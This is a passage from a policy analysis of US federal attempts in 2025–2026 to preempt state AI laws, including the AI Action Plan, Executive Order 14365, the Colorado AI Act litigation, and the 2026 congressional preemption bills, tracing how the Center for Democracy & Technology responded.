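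Under the plan, officials would review FTC investigations opened under Biden for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". They would also review the commission's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seek to change or cancel any that had the same effect. In September 2024 the FTC had announced Operation AI Comply, an initiative against companies that used AI to deceive consumers or overstated their use of it, according to Latham & Watkins. CDT had asked for more cases of this kind.

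Jain's statement did not mention the review, but other groups took sides on it. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters criticised it as an order to question past cases. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center welcomed it in the White House's collection of praise, because he thought the old legal theories would delay consumers' access to AI. Limiting the review to novel legal theories could have left ordinary fraud cases alone, but the plan did not do so. A company under investigation would have good reason to call the case against it a burden on innovation.

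### The order on "woke AI"

One of the three orders of 23 July set conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) explains that agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that models do not manipulate answers in favour of "dogmas such as DEI", and that developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order gave OMB 120 days to write guidance and allowed exceptions for national security.

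CDT told Axios that neutrality was an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. Hall argued in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the order required companies to adopt the administration's bias and call it neutral. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, disagreed. In AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), he called the order "pretty light touch" because a company could keep an ideological agenda as long as it disclosed it. OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT already met the standard.

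Chilson was right about the rule on partisan judgments, which makes an exception for judgments the user can see. But the sentence about dogmas has no such exception and names only one dogma. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". This supports Hall's complaint that the test was one-sided. How much a company had to change, though, would depend on OMB. R Street, which supported the wider plan, also worried that the order was government overreach.

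CDT's constitutional objection was narrower and relied on the Supreme Court's rule that the government cannot use its spending to control what contractors say outside their contracts. The order mostly avoids this problem because it covers the models that agencies buy. The plan is more open to the objection because it recommends contracts only with developers who keep "their systems" free of ideological bias, which could include products sold to the public. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same distinction in Iyer's collection, arguing that the government may choose what it buys but cannot stop a supplier from offering other services that convey other ideas.

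### Federal money and state laws

The plan first sought to influence state AI rules through federal funding. It recommended that agencies with "AI-related discretionary funding programs" consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the award less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. The White House did not list the programs or define a prudent law.

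How much money this put at risk depended on the meaning of "AI-related". In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) found it hard to identify any significant federal AI funding that went to states, so he thought the government would struggle to influence them unless it first offered new money. His colleague Mackenzie Arnold told Bloomberg Government (*Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights*, 2025) that the government would have "a much larger cudgel" if agencies counted broadband funding. Hall expected a broad reading and suggested to StateScoop (*Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump's AI Action Plan*, 2025) that BEAD and education grants could both be at risk. Trump's order of December 2025 did target part of the BEAD money.

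The Constitution limits what the federal government can demand in return for its grants. States must have clear notice of a condition when they accept the money, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the grant, according to Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (2025). The American Action Forum adds that the threatened loss of funds must not be so severe that a state has no real choice. The Supreme Court ruled on that ground in 2012 that Congress could not threaten to withhold all Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand coverage.

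By these tests, agencies could probably consider a state's AI rules when awarding new grants for data centres. Goodman, the Rutgers law professor, told Bloomberg Government that such conditions would likely survive a challenge. Taking back an existing school or broadband grant would be much harder to defend. Agencies would also need authority from Congress to add such a condition, and Congress had just declined to attach one to BEAD.

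### The FCC

The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Hall called this "a massive power grab" in StateScoop, because it implied that AI services' use of telecommunications networks was enough to give the FCC jurisdiction over AI.

Bullock thought the plan alluded to section 253 of the Act, which lets the FCC override state rules that block telecommunications services. He doubted this section could support broad preemption of AI laws. The FCC's powers cover particular technologies, such as telephone lines, radio spectrum and cable television. According to Venzke, courts have repeatedly stopped the agency from regulating others, most recently broadband internet service. Some courts have let a federal policy of not regulating a technology override state law, but only where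 the technology was inseparable from one the FCC does regulate, as with telephone calls made over the internet.

A few state laws were more vulnerable to FCC action. Goodman told Bloomberg Government that the FCC might target rules on labelling AI-generated election advertisements on television, or on where companies can build telecommunications equipment for AI, but she concluded that "there probably isn't much there". Hall's phrase describes the broadest claim the FCC could have made, but the plan asked only for an evaluation.

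### The coalition letter

CDT signed the coalition letter that Demand Progress sent to Trump on the day the plan came out. Demand Progress' *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) counts more than 140 signatories. The groups opposed the "reported inclusion" of a provision preempting state AI laws and reused much of their earlier letters to Congress.

Much of the letter did not match the published plan. The signatories had written it when they knew of the plan from press reports. They warned again of "total immunity", but the plan did not suspend any state law or protect any company from lawsuits. Jain's objection to hindering state officials, made after the plan was published, was more accurate.

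### Did the plan create uncertainty?

Hall's main argument in Engadget was that the plan would leave both states and technology companies in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty". He said, for example, that a federal agency might decide that Colorado's AI Act, which targets algorithmic discrimination, hindered a grant for school technology because the schools planned to teach pupils about AI. CDT's Eric Null told Bloomberg Government that Colorado's law would probably fail a federal review, but that the outcome for a narrower law, such as Tennessee's protection for musicians' voices, was much harder to predict.

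Hall told StateScoop that the moratorium had at least been clear, while the plan set "an arbitrary standard". The moratorium was less clear than he suggested, and he himself had doubted its exemption for general laws.

The plan's funding test is based on whether a state's rules are burdensome, not whether they are clear. A state could lose its grant over a strict law that every company understood, but might keep it if the law were vague and mild. Supporters nevertheless believed the plan would make the rules more predictable. Alliance for the Future's *A Win for Innovation* describes the test as a reward for "regulatory clarity" and an answer to fragmented state rules.

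The American Action Forum made a more detailed case about cost, citing a study suggesting that compliance could account for 17% of the cost of building an AI system. That figure covers all compliance, including with ethical standards, so it does not measure the cost of differences between state laws. The plan would reduce the burden only if states repealed or softened their laws to keep federal money. The think tank also stressed that the plan did not preempt state law outright. This is a good answer to the charge that the moratorium had returned, but it also means that companies still had to follow existing state laws.

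Some who liked the plan's direction acknowledged its weaknesses. The pro-market Reason Foundation warned in *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* that agencies might reward or penalise states at their discretion, citing a $100 million National Science Foundation program for university AI research as an example. In Iyer's collection, Adam Thierer of R Street praised the plan but noted that a future administration could easily undo much of it.

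Hall was right about the states, because a governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill in August 2025 could not find out which grants it might put at risk. His case was weaker for companies, whose legal duties had not changed and who already faced hundreds of state bills, but the plan did make it harder for them to predict which state laws would last. MLex's *Trump deadlines to discourage state AI laws come and go* still called regulatory certainty "a pipe dream" three months after the December 2025 order, though by then that order had given companies new reasons for doubt.

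## Preemption by executive order and by new bills, November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In 2026 Congress turned to bills that would combine preemption with federal rules for AI developers.

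### The defence bill

Using the defence bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year and members are reluctant to vote it down over a single provision. On 19 November, CDT and more than 200 other organisations wrote to congressional leaders and the heads of the armed services committees to oppose the plan. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), had more signatories than the first letter against the moratorium in May.

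Much of the text came from the earlier letters, including the overstated claim that AI companies would be unaccountable. The newer material was about children and law enforcement. The signatories described chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves. They also named attorneys general, including those of Texas and Alabama, who had shown interest in acting against AI companies under state law. They cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI and data security, which shows support for rules but not a preference for state over federal ones.

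A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general also sent Congress a letter, according to JD Supra's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. After the proposal failed, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a terrible provision", LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported. Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

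### Executive Order 14365

Trump's order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* (2026).

The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those it thought the task force should challenge. According to the law firm Covington, the list had to include, at a minimum, laws that "require AI models to alter truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The department could also list state laws that promote innovation.

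States on the list could lose their "non-deployment" BEAD broadband funds, the part of a state's allocation that does not go towards building networks, but only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* notes. Other agencies had to consider whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing AI laws or not enforcing existing ones.

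The order directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require companies to change a model's truthful outputs would make them violate the federal ban on deceptive practices. It also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

Arroyo's summary of the order for Lawfare places its exceptions in the section on the draft law. They tell the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or state procurement, but they do not stop the task force from suing over such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child safety laws alone, but a later adviser could change that policy.

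### Why an order cannot void a state law

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025) dismissed the order as "threats and bluster" and quoted CDT's Travis Hall, who told The New York Times, "The president cannot pre-empt state laws through an executive order, full stop." Hall was right, because a president's instruction to his own officials is not a federal law that can override a state's. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that Congress has not given the president the power to preempt state AI rules.

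Givens said that "only Congress can preempt state laws", though an agency's regulations can also override state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The order's success therefore depended on what courts and agencies could do with their existing powers.

| Instrument | What it would take to displace a state law | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department lawsuits | A court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with valid federal law | Intervention against Colorado's AI Act |
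| Commerce Department list | It has no legal force and only identifies targets | Unpublished by June |
| Conditions on broadband and other grants | The state would have to give up its law to keep the money, and Congress must have authorised the condition | Broadband notice unpublished by June |
| FCC disclosure standard | A final rule, and authority over AI from Congress | FCC still waiting in June |
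| FTC policy statement | A court that agrees the state law conflicts with the FTC Act | Proposed statement on 1 July |

The June entries come from Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

One likely ground for the lawsuits was the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts derive from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It prevents states from favouring their own businesses over those elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a state would probably lose if it burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones, but that the laws the administration named would probably survive. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump attempts to preempt state AI regulation through executive order* (2025), a law does not violate the doctrine merely because it affects markets in other states. This weakens the complaint that California is in effect regulating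 the whole country.

The FCC had already raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws in a notice of inquiry in September 2025. State attorneys general replied that it had no authority to do so, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. TechFreedom, a think tank that wants a federal regulatory sandbox for AI, reached the same conclusion in *On AI regulation, FCC, FTC must stay within statutory authority*.

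The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on its proposed statement. The commission suggested that designing a chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs could deceive consumers, and gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that might expose companies to federal liability (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). EPIC (2026) objected that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC cannot preempt state law. The first objection is strong because deception normally requires a misleading claim or omission, and a company that openly adjusts its model to comply with a statute has not obviously done either.

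### Pressure on the states

Givens told Bloomberg that the order was "designed to chill state-level action". Two cases support her claim. Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. In Missouri, opponents of a bill on AI liability warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband money. The administration was more tolerant of bills on companion chatbots and child protection.

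But Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) found that 29 states still enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026. It concluded that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws without dramatically reducing the number of laws passed.

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it. Illinois enacted a safety law for advanced models on 6 July with Anthropic's support. Anthropic has backed increasingly strong state bills, while OpenAI has tried to get states to adopt a common baseline, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

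### The Colorado case

The order had its clearest effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job. In a 2025 newsletter, the Center for Democracy & Technology called the act a "landmark law" and reported being closely involved in deliberations over it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the Act, and the Justice Department then intervened on its side. Jung writes that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department intervened, and that the court blocked enforcement three days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) states that Colorado rewrote the Act before any court had ruled on the suits. The two accounts fit together if the court's order only gave effect to the pause and did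 not decide whether the Act was lawful.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration thus helped to weaken a state law without winning a judgment against it. The lawsuit was not the only cause, since Colorado was already reconsidering the Act in 2025. The state also continued to regulate AI. Its attorney general proposed rules on 11 August to implement the new law, according to the law firm Proskauer.

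Polis had signed the replacement law before the FTC used Colorado as its example in July. No court had ruled on the FTC's theory as of late November.

### From the White House framework to a federal floor

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the legislative proposals that the order had called for. In the four-page document, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", as quoted in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. States would keep their general police powers, zoning and control over their own purchasing. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

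The distinction between developing AI and using it addresses one objection to the 2025 moratorium, which would have covered both. The phrase "undue burdens" is much less precise, and a court could apply it as easily to a notice requirement for employers as to a rule for frontier developers.

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, the 269-page draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would preempt state laws on model development for three years. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would override frontier safety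 laws in California, New York and Illinois but spare state rules on the use of AI and general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the draft preemption bill. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes the draft as a federal ban on states regulating AI, but the draft would spare some state laws. The groups had better reason to object to losing the three state laws on frontier AI, since Congress could extend the preemption or let the federal duties go unenforced.

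Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would preserve general laws, state procurement, protections for minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

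On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption". It would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. The wording matters because someone will have to decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal one or merely different. For example, a state might require fewer audits but publish their results.

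Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the prospects for a floor there. Industry may see little reason to support one.

### The case for a single standard in 2026

Supporters of preemption had moved partly away from the moratorium. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus that preemption should come only with a national framework. But in January, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress for a temporary, targeted pause on certain AI-specific state laws while it developed lasting rules. The signatories argued that Congress had often used preemption to give important industries one predictable standard.

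When Trump signed the December order, he said companies needed "a central source of approval" and could not go to "California, New York and various other places", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). But the order did not create a central regulator. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticised the administration for attacking state laws well before it had a durable federal framework to replace them.

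CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it cannot show whether state laws slow adoption. Wagener's count of state legislation is more useful, and shows that legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 but enacted only 131.

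Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a commentary in favour of federal legislation, disputes that a patchwork exists, arguing that the states that have acted are increasingly setting de facto national standards. This is plausible for frontier models, since a developer can follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. That approach works less well if two states require incompatible reports or if one state's rule is bad.

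Trahan gained another argument for a federal statute in June, when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The company withdrew both from public use worldwide until officials lifted the controls at the end of the month. "No law. No process. No oversight," Trahan said of how officials were deciding who could use new models. Her complaint supports clear federal rules, but those rules could either set a minimum that states may exceed or bar states from going further.

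### Would CDT accept a federal standard?

Hall told The New York Times that Congress had considered preemption and rejected it, and "should continue to reject" it. Givens called it a "misguided and unpopular policy". Both were responding to the order and to proposals that would have displaced state laws without comparable federal protections, and both had objected to the moratorium because it would have done the same. Their remarks do not necessarily mean that they opposed every kind of preemption.

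The November letter is the best guide to what CDT would accept. Its signatories asked for "meaningful federal protections" and for states to remain able to lead. A federal law could meet both requests only if it let states go beyond its standards, however strict those standards were.

None of these statements commits CDT to supporting a floor, and all predate the White House framework and the 2026 bills. EPIC and Demand Progress, which do not speak for CDT, have criticised some of those proposals. Trahan's revision is closer to the November letter than the June draft was, provided the final text lets states set stricter rules on audits and incident reporting.
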